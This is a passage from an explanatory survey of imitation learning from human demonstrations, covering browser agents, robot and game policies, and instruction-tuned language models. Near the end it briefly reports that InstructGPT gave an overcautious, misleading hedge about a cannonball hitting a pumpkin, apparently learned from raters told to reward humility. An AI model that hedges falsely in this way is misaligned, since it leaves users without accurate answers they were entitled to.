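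Crowd workers can make the same mistake because they read the same instructions, use the same awkward controls and work under the same pay scheme. If 70 of 100 workers hurry past the vase because the requester pays per search, an imitator that takes the most probable action will hurry past it every time.

Voting on one action at a time can also produce behaviour that no worker would choose. Minecraft players do nothing in 35% of their actions, so doing nothing will often be the most probable choice, and an agent that always picks the most probable action may never move again. If 5% of workers turn off at each doorway in a long corridor, most of them eventually turn, but an agent that follows the majority at each doorway never does. Choosing actions at random according to their probabilities at least gives rare but necessary actions a chance. Chess suits voting unusually well because a player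 can't pass and every move changes the board.

### Estimating who is good

A plain vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, weigh people by skill instead, without knowing in advance who is skilled. The software only needs to know which person made which recording. It assumes that

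probability that a person takes an action = ρ π*(*a* | *s*) + (1 − ρ) / *A*

Here π* is an ideal policy, *s* is the situation, *A* is the number of possible actions and ρ is the person's expertise, from 0 (pressing keys at random) to 1 (acting exactly as the ideal policy does). On a task with six keys and one right answer, a person with an expertise of 0.4 presses the right key half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time.

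Training estimates the ideal policy and each person's expertise, ρ, together by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. If a worker keeps doing things that nobody else does in similar situations, the best fit is a low ρ, which reduces that worker's influence on the policy. Expertise can also depend on the situation, so ρ can be high for one person at the sink and for another with the vacuum cleaner. If every ρ is 1, the method reduces to ordinary behaviour cloning.

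To see whether this could beat the best demonstrator, Beliaev and colleagues joined three small simulated tasks: unlocking a door, getting past lava, and reaching a green square. Each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.44, and the imitator earned 0.70 by combining their strengths. The advantage disappeared when the demonstrators acted correctly half the time on their weak tasks. The best of them then earned 0.90 and the imitator 0.86.

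These demonstrators made random mistakes, as the method assumes. People's mistakes fit that assumption less well. The team also tested the method on recordings of six people of varying skill controlling a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of these people, the method that estimates expertise succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a strong version of behaviour cloning. With all six people's recordings, the two methods tied at 78.0%. This test compares one imitator with another, so it doesn't show that either outperformed the people.

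In the same table, discarding the weaker demonstrators made ordinary cloning less successful. It succeeded 66.0% of the time when it learned from only the two best people, and 78.0% when it learned from all six. The extra recordings helped more than their lower quality hurt, at least with only 100 recordings from the best pair.

On Lichess games, the method correctly ranked five groups of players by strength without seeing their ratings. But it can't detect an error that everyone makes, because it treats whatever the group agrees on as ideal. It also needs enough recordings from each person to judge their skill, and many crowd workers contribute only a few minutes.

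### Learning from a ranking

People can often tell which of two attempts is better even if neither is good. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such rankings to work out a reward function. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give every situation a reward, so that better attempts have higher totals. If two attempts have totals *R*₁ and *R*₂, the network's probability that the second is better is

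exp(*R*₂) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If two attempts have total rewards of 1 and 2, the predicted probability that the second is better is 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct ranking, so minimizing it widens the gap between the totals of good and bad attempts. Comparing short clips instead of whole attempts turned a handful of recordings into thousands of examples. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn as much of the learned reward as possible.

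The policy can outperform the demonstrations because the learned reward can be higher for behaviour better than any of them. Suppose a robot moves forward one metre in the worst recording and five in the best. A network that has learned to reward forward movement will give a higher total reward to a robot that covers 20 metres. Imitation alone would never train a robot to go that far. On several Atari games and simulated walking tasks, T-REX often achieved more than twice the score of the best demonstration.

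A ranking of the recordings also provides information that actions alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if a person might be getting everything wrong, their behaviour fits a reward and its opposite equally well. The opposite reward would reverse the ranking, so the ranking rules it out if the ranker was trying to put better recordings first.

The walking demonstrations came from a program at successive stages of its training, and the team ranked them by their true scores, so these tests involved no human demonstrators or judges. Brown and colleagues found that the method still works when the ranking contains a good deal of error. They also report that it can learn from a beginner who improves unevenly, using only the order of the attempts as the ranking. This would suit crowd projects, because workers improve with practice and software already records the order of their attempts.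 However, the robot still needs somewhere to practise, and the learned reward has to remain sensible in situations far better than any it was trained on, which seems more plausible for running forwards than for tidying a kitchen.

### 2.4 million computer tasks

If the task comes with its own reward, researchers don't need to infer one. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) combined such a reward with an unusually large set of human demonstrations. They used MiniWob++, a collection of 104 small web browser tasks, such as clicking a button, forwarding an email or booking a flight to match an instruction. A program scores each attempt.

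Humphreys and colleagues recruited 77 people through a crowdsourcing platform and paid them by the hour. Over about 6,300 hours, participants recorded more than 2.4 million demonstrations, which averaged under ten seconds each. The team removed the roughly 5% of attempts that failed and cut out pauses. Earlier researchers had trained an imitator on 17 hours of recordings of these tasks, and it solved only 5% more tasks than random clicking.

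Their agent received the picture on the screen, the written instruction and the underlying text and structure of the web page. It also received a list of the strings that it might have to type, which spared it from learning to spell them out. It could move the mouse, click, drag, scroll, press keys or enter one of the listed strings. A single network learned all 104 tasks from two losses with equal weight:

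total loss = imitation loss + reinforcement learning loss

The imitation loss came from people's recordings, and the reinforcement learning loss from the agent's own attempts.

Humphreys and colleagues show their averages only in a chart, but Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (*From Pixels to UI Actions*, 2023) calculated them for 59 of the tasks from the task-by-task scores. The figures for reinforcement learning alone are rougher because Kim, Baldi and McAleer (*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, 2023) estimated them from the original charts. Their estimates, which they describe as generous, average about 62 for the same 59 tasks.

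| Score out of 100 | People | Imitation alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 59 tasks | 94.3 | 38.7 | about 62 | 96.3 |
| Booking a flight (not among the 59) | 87 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| Dragging numbers into order | 92 | 11 | 0 | 97 |
| Entering a date | 97 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving items (not among the 59) | 18 | 13 | 69 | 88 |

Booking a flight shows why combining imitation with reinforcement learning works. The task has over 1.9 billion variations and requires a long series of correct clicks, so an agent that starts by acting at random never earns a reward. An agent trained only by imitation knows roughly what to do but makes a mistake in almost every attempt. When an agent is trained with both losses, imitation produces the early successes, as it did in Minecraft, and the agent then learns from the reward to succeed reliably.

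The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, and tuned the settings by hand. The gaps between 38.7, 62 and 96.3 are much too large for this to matter. It might matter for the agent's two-point lead over people, and Humphreys and colleagues claim only that the agent matched people on average. Some of its wins are also weak evidence of skill. People did badly at the moving-items task, for example, probably because their connection delayed the mouse. The agent scored nothing on a task that required commands in a Unix terminal, which people could do after some training. It also scored nothing on a memory game, because it looked at the screen only about twice a second and missed some of the flashes it had to remember.

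The amount of human data made a large difference. With a thousandth of the recordings, or about six hours, adding imitation gave no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone. Performance rose steadily with more data, up to the full dataset. Training one agent on all the tasks also worked much better than training a separate agent for each, given the same amount of practice per task.

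When the team took away the list of strings, the agent learned from people's recordings to highlight text in the instruction and drag it into the right box. It would have been unlikely to learn this from a reward.

### Imitating the results of a search

Imitation alone can score higher than 38.7. Shaw and colleagues trained a network on the same people's demonstrations of the 59 tasks, with only the picture on the screen as input. Plain behaviour cloning scored 66.5 when the network had first learned to reconstruct the structure of web pages from screenshots, and 17.1 when it had not. So a large part of the gap between an imitator's score and the best it could reach may come from how well it can read the screen, a skill that more demonstrations teach inefficiently.

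To go further, the researchers used a reward without any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before each action, software explored the possible outcomes of several of the imitator's most probable choices, much as a chess program looks ahead. It evaluated them using the task's own reward and a second network's estimate of how promising each situation was. This imitator-guided search scored 91.7. The team recorded its successful attempts, trained the policy on them with the ordinary supervised loss, and repeated the cycle.

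| Score out of 100, average of 59 tasks | Policy acting alone | Policy with search |
|---|---|---|
| After training on people's demonstrations | 66.5 | 91.7 |
| After one round of search | 93.1 | 98.4 |
| After two rounds | 96.2 | not reported |

The final policy scored 96.2, compared with 94.3 for people. It was still an imitator, but it now copied its own earlier version combined with a search, which performed better than the average crowd worker. Using the reward to select what to copy raised the limit on how well the imitator could perform.

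The final policy scored between 96.1 and 96.4 on three different sets of task variations, so its lead over people isn't due to an easy test set. But the human score of 94.3 is an average over people who had different amounts of practice and had to cope with delays. A careful person with a fast connection would probably do better. The search also needs a task that software can reset and replay exactly, with an automatic score at the end, and a booking on a real airline's website offers neither.

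### Adding a reward to the house searches

In the 2023 follow-up to the house-search study, Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a policy on 77,000 human demonstrations and then continued with reinforcement learning. Humphreys and colleagues had used both losses at once, whereas this agent was free to move away from imitation in the second stage. The resulting system, PIRLNav, found its target 65% of the time, five percentage points more than the best earlier system. Because that comparison is with another group's agent, it doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning added to the imitator.

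After training switched from imitation to reward, agents that had started by imitating people ended up better than those that had started by imitating shortest routes or exploration software. This held even when the team matched the starting agents' success rates in the training houses. One possible reason is that copying a thorough search gives an agent more useful habits to build on than copying a lucky one.

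With more demonstrations, the imitators started from a better policy and reinforcement learning improved them less. A project with little money to pay demonstrators can therefore make up for some of the missing demonstrations by spending more computer time on reinforcement learning, as long as it has a simulator and a rule for judging success.

Adding a reward to imitation doesn't guarantee that an agent will match its demonstrator. Tuyls and colleagues list a NetHack agent, trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, that scored 10,588. This is better than their own best imitator but far below the 17,274 scored by the demonstrator, AutoAscend.

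### When no program can keep score

Every reward in these experiments came from a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. Humphreys and colleagues point out that this avoids the difficulty of working out what people want, because each MiniWob++ instruction corresponds exactly to a rule that a program can check. Nobody has such a rule for a request like "tidy up a bit", so rewards for it could not be computed this way.

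In 2022, DeepMind used human judgement as the reward for agents that had learned by imitation to follow people's instructions in a simulated playroom. People watched the agents' attempts and marked moments when an agent seemed to get closer to its goal or further from it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these marks, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. The agents improved on all the team's measures, including their success rate, as judged by people who gave them new instructions.

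The people judging the attempts only had to recognise progress at moving objects around the playroom, which is often easier than making that progress. The agent could therefore, in principle, become more skilful than anyone who had trained it, though it would still learn any mistake that the judges consistently failed to notice.

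## Generalising to new instructions, places and tasks

A person can "tidy up a bit" in a kitchen they have never entered. An imitator has only recordings of other kitchens to learn from, and how well it performs depends on what differs from those recordings. Suppose crowdworkers have recorded a robot arm putting red cups and blue plates on tables in a few kitchens.

| What is new | Example | What the imitator has to do |
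|---|---|---|
| Starting position | A red cup ten centimetres further left | Adjust a recorded movement |
| Combination | A blue cup | Treat colour and type of object separately |
| Object or place | A teapot, or another kitchen | Pick out what matters in an unfamiliar picture |
| Task | Wiping the cup | Understand the instruction and find movements that carry it out |

The categories overlap, since a teapot may also need an unfamiliar grip, but some can be much harder than others. In Habitat-Web's object-moving task, the imitator succeeded about as often with new pairings of familiar objects and destinations, but only half as often in new houses.

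### Stating the goal

If there is a cup and a plate on the counter, the picture alone doesn't show which one the robot should pick up. *Goal conditioning* means giving the policy a statement of the task, such as a written instruction, along with its observations. The behaviour cloning loss becomes

loss = Σ −log π_θ(*a* | *o*, *g*)

where *g* is the goal. If half the workers at this counter had to move the cup and half the plate, a policy without *g* would reach for each of them half the time, however many recordings it learned from. With *g*, it can learn a different action for each instruction. One network can then serve many tasks and share what they have in common, such as how to cross a room or close a gripper. The house-search robot used a simple version of this, because its inputs included the type of object to find.

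The goal also gives the policy part of the workers' aim, which their actions alone don't show. But if the instruction doesn't mention something, such as the vase on the short route to the chair, the policy will still copy whatever the workers did about it.

Words can be hard to match to objects. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of stating the goal to otherwise identical policies for a robot arm. The robot had to throw away a particular item, fetch a drink, press a button or pour from a container, always among similar-looking objects. On a scale of 0 to 100 that rewarded completed stages and speed, the policies scored 40 to 63 with text, 57 to 85 with a dot on the target and 88 to 95 with a box drawn round it. The text policy did worst even though the team tested it only on familiar objects. A box also shows the object's size, which helps the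 robot open its gripper to the right width. However, a separate detector had to find the target and draw the box, so the policy no longer had to match words to objects.

### Improvised instructions

DeepMind tested goal conditioning with written instructions on a much larger scale in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). The study used the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms whose layout, toys and furniture changed in every episode. Two people each controlled a virtual robot there. One, the *setter*, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around and typed an instruction that suited the room. The other, the *solver*, had to carry it out or answer a question. They had up to two minutes and took 55 seconds on average.

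The researchers wrote only 24 base prompts, plus up to ten optional additions such as a request to refer to objects by colour. In 610,608 episodes, or about 9,300 hours of play, people turned these prompts into 320,144 different instructions. Letting people improvise produced variety efficiently, although these are different wordings, and many must have asked for much the same thing.

Improvised instructions can also be ambiguous. One setter, apparently looking at a red toy aeroplane, asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table, and the episode counted as a success.

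The team started with behaviour cloning, then added two training tasks to help the agent connect words with pictures. In one, the agent judged whether an instruction and a picture came from the same episode. In the other, it identified which coloured objects were in view, and the simulator supplied the answers during training.

Copying alone gives an agent no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, so the team also added *interactive training*. One copy of the agent played the setter and made up an instruction, and another tried to carry it out. A separate network, the *discriminator*, estimated the probability *D* that a short sequence of the solver's views came from a person instead of the agent. The solver then learned by reinforcement learning from

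reward = −ln(1 − *D*)

The reward is 0.11 if the discriminator gives a 10% chance that the solver is a person, and 2.30 if it gives 90%. The discriminator also received the instruction. When the researchers changed the colour in an instruction so that no object in the room matched it, the same behaviour earned little reward.

Early in training, the agent's own instructions were often impossible to carry out. So in half of the practice episodes, software recreated a recorded room and replayed the human setter's actions. People then watched thousands of episodes and judged whether each agent had done what the setter asked.

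| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning without the instruction or without the pictures | under 5% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.1% |
| With the word and picture exercises | 37.3% |
| With interactive training as well | 46.8% |
| With replayed human setters as well | 57.0% |
| People | over 90% |

When people gave the best agent instructions live, it succeeded 59.0% of the time. Practice added about 20 points in all, slightly more than the 17 points from the word and picture exercises. But practice didn't work without imitation. In a simpler test, which involved putting a named object on a bed, an agent trained with the discriminator and no behaviour cloning never improved on its random starting point.

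The agents with interactive training predicted people's recorded actions less accurately than those trained only to imitate, but the judges rated them more successful. Park and Levine later found a similar mismatch between prediction accuracy and success in robot arms.

### Orange ducks and drums

To test whether an agent could handle a new combination of familiar words, the Playroom team picked orange ducks at random and removed the roughly 23,000 training episodes that contained one. The agent still saw other orange objects and ducks in other colours. When it later had to lift an orange duck from among other ducks, or name the colour of one, it did almost as well as an agent trained on all the episodes. The test is clean because the team could use the simulator to check every room for orange ducks, but it covers only one combination.

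In another test, the team removed all episodes whose instructions contained "put", "position" or "place" from the training data, then restored some of them. The agent reached 60% of its full-dataset score when trained on an eighth of these episodes along with all the other instructions, but only 7% when trained on that eighth alone. Most of what an agent needs to place a toy on a shelf, such as recognising the toy and picking it up, also appears in recordings of other tasks. Humphreys and colleagues similarly found that one agent trained on all their browser tasks did better than separate agents.

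DeepMind's follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), used a larger simulated house and nearly three years of play, with 778,808 different instructions. The new agent, MIA, used neither interactive training nor the simulator's answers. It learned through behaviour cloning and by matching instructions to pictures, and it chose eight movements at a time instead of one. In live sessions with people who weren't trying to make it fail, it succeeded more than 70% of the time, which was 75% of the rate people achieved in the same role.

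Much of this improvement came from better design. When trained on the original Playroom recordings, MIA beat the earlier behaviour cloning agent by 20% on average in automatically scored tests, even though the earlier agent had help from the simulator.

MIA couldn't handle nouns or verbs that were missing from its recordings. When the team introduced a drum, the agent needed up to 12 hours of new demonstrations to learn to lift it and name its colour. It also couldn't follow the instruction to "clear" a table or shelf until it had trained on about an hour of examples. These amounts are small compared with the original three years of recordings, so the earlier training made new words easier to learn.

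### More kitchens or more recordings

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues studied what kind of extra data most helps a policy generalise, using single tasks that people demonstrated with a handheld gripper. They varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations per environment-object pair, then tested the policies on new objects in new environments. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects, while the gains from extra demonstrations levelled off.

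A power law here means that

shortfall from a perfect score = *β* *X*^*α*

where *X* is the number of environments or objects, and *β* and *α* are constants fitted to the data, with *α* below zero. If *α* is −0.75, doubling *X* cuts the shortfall by about 40%. A policy that is 50 points short of perfect would be about 30 short with twice as many objects, 18 with four times as many and 11 with eight times as many. Each doubling therefore buys fewer points than the last.

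Crowds provide variety almost automatically. A laboratory can record thousands of demonstrations at one bench, whereas 4,000 people who film their chores at home show about 4,000 different homes. Ehsani and colleagues' house-search results also suggest that variety helps, since the same number of routes worked much better as training data when they came from 10,000 houses instead of 100. *RoboPocket* (2026) followed Lin and colleagues' approach and gathered demonstrations of a single task, arranging a computer mouse on a mat, in 32 environments with 47 pairs of objects.

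Wu, Ma and colleagues then examined how much added variety helps. For each of their tasks, they recorded 16 kinds of object in four environments, with 100 demonstrations per object. For two of the tasks, they trained 76 policies on different subsets of this data and tested each 480 times, on 16 unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar environment. Scores rose with the number of objects but levelled off, reaching about 85 with 16 objects and 50 demonstrations per object. On the rubbish task, halving the number of demonstrations clearly lowered scores with four objects but hardly mattered with 16.

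Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains approach a ceiling, and they criticise the power law for implying unlimited growth. This criticism is overstated, because if the gap between the score and 100 shrinks by a power law, the score never exceeds 100. An exponential curve did fit their results better, but they tested only five object counts, from one to 16, which is too few to show what would happen with 100 objects.

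The choice of objects also mattered on the rubbish task, where policies trained on objects of very different shapes did markedly better than those trained on the same number of similar ones. It made little difference on the drinks task, where the containers were much alike.

### The last few millimetres

A robot can recognise every object and still fail because it is slightly inaccurate. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations accuracy requires. Their simulated robot arm had to push a square peg into a hole, with the objects in new positions each time. If *N* is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate and *P* is the clearance between peg and hole, their results fit

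log₂ *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *m*, *n* and *c* are fitted constants. As *P* approaches *c*, the number of demonstrations grows without limit, so *c* is the tightest fit the system could ever manage. For the peg, *c* was 2.35 millimetres. For a 50% success rate, the fitted curve gives about 430 demonstrations at a clearance of 10 millimetres, 1,900 at 5 and 7,300 at 4. At 3 millimetres it gives nearly two million. The largest numbers are extrapolations, because training used datasets of a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

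Near the limit, changing the system helps far more than collecting more of the same data:

| Change to the peg task | Tightest possible fit (*c*) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.35 mm |
| No camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| More direct demonstrator | 1.27 mm |
| Less variation in the objects and their placement | 1.00 mm |

The original demonstrator was a cautious program that realigned the peg at the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. The more direct program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. But after the researchers threw out the failures, its recordings were easier to copy, because a policy didn't have to choose between realigning again and pushing based on similar-looking pictures.

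Both demonstrators were programs, and a person with shaky hands might make errors that neither did. The experiment still suggests that a crowd project with a precise task should keep recordings of people who act decisively, even if they fail often. This seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that an imitator needs examples of recovery. A policy may need those examples more when it has drifted far from the recordings than when it is a millimetre from the hole.

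### Twenty thousand hours

Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. Robot companies now train one network on many tasks, then adapt it to a new task with a few more demonstrations. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a network called LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of teleoperated recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot. A VLA, or *vision-language-action* model, is a network trained on text and images and then trained to control a robot. On 25 test tasks, success rose steadily as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off.

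This is compatible with the levelling off that Wu, Ma and colleagues found with 16 objects, since 20,000 hours contain far more variety. The team gave LingBot-VLA 130 demonstrations of every test task, so the result isn't evidence that it can do tasks it has never seen. Even with those demonstrations, it completed only 16.9% of attempts on the full set of 100 tasks, compared with 13.0% for the best of the three competing models. Partial progress was more common, at about 35% for LingBot-VLA.

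Agents trained on large collections seem to need fewer demonstrations to learn a new task, but they still need some. In a test on eight tasks, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than its closest competitor did with 130. Allshire and colleagues found that policies for delicate jobs, such as taking a credit card out of a wallet, improved when the earlier training used 7,000 hours instead of 3,500.

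Hours are also a loose measure of what a dataset contains. *Physical AI* notes that robot recordings are so alike that much of a large dataset behaves like repeated data. The survey also lists a power law that the company Generalist AI reported for more than 270,000 hours, but the law describes how well a network predicts recorded actions, which is often a poor guide to how well a robot performs. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) argues that the volume of data makes each skill reliable, while its diversity determines whether a robot can do a new task. The results from objects and environments support this, but nobody has yet varied hours and diversity separately at 20,000 hours.

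### Robots without demonstrations of the task

In a stricter test, the robot must do a task that was not in its training data, given only an instruction and no demonstrations. *π0.7* (2026) describes a general robot model that often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. It succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that was not used to demonstrate them.

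It is hard to establish what is new to a model trained on such a large dataset. The altered Playroom data contained no orange ducks, but no simulator can list everything in a robot dataset. The π0.7 team accepts that the model may mostly be "remixing" skills from other situations and argues that this is what generalising to new combinations means. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful robot. But the 60% to 80% rate is for tasks whose parts are probably familiar, and the rate for a movement unlike any in the recordings could be much lower.

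Researchers can also fill in combinations of robot and skill that are missing from the data. In *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) use recordings in which each robot demonstrates only some of the skills. A recorded command specifies where the tool should go, so software finds other robots that could reach the same position and uses the command as a training example for them too. This improved performance on the missing combinations.

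Some of the strongest results on new tasks now come from systems that were not trained to imitate people operating robots. According to *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026), general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots directly and generalise better than vision-language-action models. The study divides the problem into understanding what a task requires and moving the robot to do it. Its system, ZAP, starts with a small model already trained on text and images. ZAP then practises simple movements in a simulator and learns from its successful attempts, without any recordings from real robots.

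ZAP succeeded on 96.7% of real-world tests, matching GPT-6 Astra at a seventeenth of the cost. The tests included passing an object between two arms in mid-air and making a checkmating move on a chessboard, neither of which was in its training. Robot demonstrations could not easily cover every board game a person might set up, but a model that can already play chess only needs training in how to move the pieces.

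Knowledge from text and images isn't enough without some training in movement. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tested a general model in 1,200 attempts at unfamiliar simulated tasks, and it succeeded 5.4% of the time. After reinforcement learning on other tasks in two other simulators, it succeeded 37.3% of the time. The model had learned something about movement that carried over to new tasks, new scenes and a new simulator.

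### Fifty unfamiliar games

Games allow a more direct comparison between demonstrations and general models. For *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 568 web games so that software could measure a player's progress, and kept 50 of them, with 287 tasks, for testing. The scores below are average progress towards the goal.

| Player | Progress in unfamiliar games |
|---|---|
| People playing for the first time | 69.4% |
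| GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, a general model | 58.9% |
| Game2Player-9B, after training on demonstrations | 31.2% |
| PLAYER-1, two models trained on human play | 19.0% and 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the model that became Game2Player-9B | 14.3% |
| GameScaling, trained on human play | 9.6% |

The general models played almost as well as people, but the game paused while a model was deciding, whereas people had to play in real time. The models trained on human play did far worse. They are much smaller than the leading general models, and Jiang and colleagues had to adapt the software that connected them to the games, so the gap doesn't reflect only the value of human demonstrations. PLAYER-1 was also trained with reinforcement learning after it had learned to imitate people.

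Game2Player-9B gives better evidence of what demonstrations add, because its score can be compared with the same model's score before training. Its progress more than doubled after it was trained to imitate 307 hours of play from 518 other games. The demonstrators were programs and AI models, which is an advantage because their goals and results are known exactly.

Much of what the model learned was how to use the controls. In a platform game where the length of a key press determines how far the character jumps, a smaller version of the model got 12.3% of the way before training and 92.5% afterwards. It specified how long to hold a key on 1% of its presses before training and 47% afterwards.

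The recordings from AI players, which included a short reason for each action, were especially useful. About 190,000 of these examples raised the smaller model's progress from 12.7% to 25.1% with its extended reasoning switched off, while 1.37 million examples from programs raised it to 17.3%. The reasons may have helped because they gave the player's immediate aim, much as an instruction gives the overall goal. But the AI players also saw the same screenshots and paused at the same points as the model in the test, which could explain the difference even if the reasons had no effect.

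### Demonstrations and pretraining

*Pretraining* is the broad training a model receives before it is adapted to a particular job, and for general models it consists largely of text and images. Its contribution varies too much between tasks for a single percentage to be meaningful. MIA had to learn "drum" from new recordings, whereas a model pretrained on large amounts of text and millions of pictures has already learned what a drum is. In the game and robot tests, most of the ability to understand an unfamiliar task seems to come from pretraining. But the leading models have also had a lot of reinforcement learning, and their makers don't publish everything that went into them, so some of that ability may come from something other than text and images.

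Demonstrations contribute more to the movements themselves. *MotorMind* (2026) notes that robot models trained on recorded actions are still limited by what the recordings cover, and that a new setting often requires new demonstrations. Practice in a simulator can replace some demonstrations, as ZAP shows, but the simulator has to reproduce the relevant physics, which is harder for cardboard or cloth than for chess pieces.

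Learning to fold a cardboard box took a lot of human help even after thousands of hours of earlier demonstrations. At first, Allshire and colleagues' model never folded the box on a real robot. The team recorded ten more hours under stricter rules so that everyone folded the box similarly, but performance reached only 24%. The model seemed to have learned the steps but failed at the small corrections between them. The team then used a form of DAgger in which a person took over whenever the robot struggled. Each round added only an hour or so of recordings, and performance improved substantially.

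## Language models trained on people's answers and choices

A language model is also a policy, and its actions are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages and other documents, so it starts out imitating whoever wrote them.

A language model that continues documents may not do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead produced three more story-writing exercises, which could plausibly come next on a web page of exercises but are no use to someone who wants a story.

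*Supervised fine-tuning* tackles this with behaviour cloning on text. A person receives a question or instruction, called a *prompt*, and writes the answer that a good assistant would give. The written answer is the demonstration, and the loss is the same as for a robot's key presses:

loss = Σ −log π_θ(next token | prompt and answer so far)

The sum usually covers only the tokens of the answer, because the model has to learn to write answers, not prompts.

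Errors can compound in text too. If the model begins an answer with the wrong name, it has to predict the next token after a name that no labeller wrote.

### Forty labellers

To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after testing how well candidates recognised harmful or sensitive text. Most of the contractors spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts were their own, and the rest came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model.

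This small dataset worked better for its purpose than much larger ones. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred these two models' answers to those of the model trained on the 13,000 demonstrations only 27% and 30% of the time. The public collections were weighted towards tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, whereas over half of the customers' prompts were requests for open-ended writing or ideas.

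The loss on held-out answers started to rise after one pass through the demonstrations. The team made 16 passes anyway, because people preferred the results.

Imitation was only the first stage. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, using the same formula for pairs that T-REX uses for Atari games. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the imitator to raise

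*r*(answer) − *β* ln[π(answer) / π_imitator(answer)]

where *r* is the predicted reward and *β* sets how strongly the policy has to stay close to the imitator. An answer that the new policy makes ten times as probable as the imitator did loses 2.3*β* points.

Labellers preferred the final model to the imitator 73% of the time, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 prompted with carefully chosen examples 71% of the time. The imitator did better than the prompted GPT-3 in the team's tests, but the final model's similar win rates against the two suggest the difference was modest. Ranking probably helped so much because judging an answer is easier than writing one, and because it gave the model feedback on its own mistakes.

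A model trained on labellers' rankings also learns their tastes and those of the researchers who instruct them. InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and it answered that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility. The labellers agreed in only about 73% of comparisons, so even this small group did not share a single set of preferences for the model to learn.

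### Lawyers and copywriters

Labs now recruit many of their demonstrators by profession. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and took a job training it through the data company Mercor. She joined several hundred people who made up questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told her which company's model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager later announced that it was over.

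AI companies pay professionals for these lists of criteria because no program can score a financial analysis or an advertisement. The companies can use one list to score any number of the model's own attempts, whereas an ideal answer gives the model only a single example to copy.

About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, according to 凤凰网. Katya's first advertisement offered $45 an hour or more for copywriting, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer civil rights lawyers $400 an hour. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who take this work are professionals facing layoffs, writers short of work, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Demand is still growing, and Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and find customers among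 Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Some of the answers come from chatbots, either because a worker secretly used one or because a developer chose to copy a stronger model.

### Copying ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what language models learn from imitating the answers of a much more capable model, ChatGPT. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on nearly 90,000 of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

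About 70 workers on Mechanical Turk compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the same training made the models worse:

| Correct answers to factual questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
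| Before imitation | 17% | 20% |
| After training on ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of prompts | 10% | 15% |
| After training on its answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |
| ChatGPT itself | 31% | 31% |

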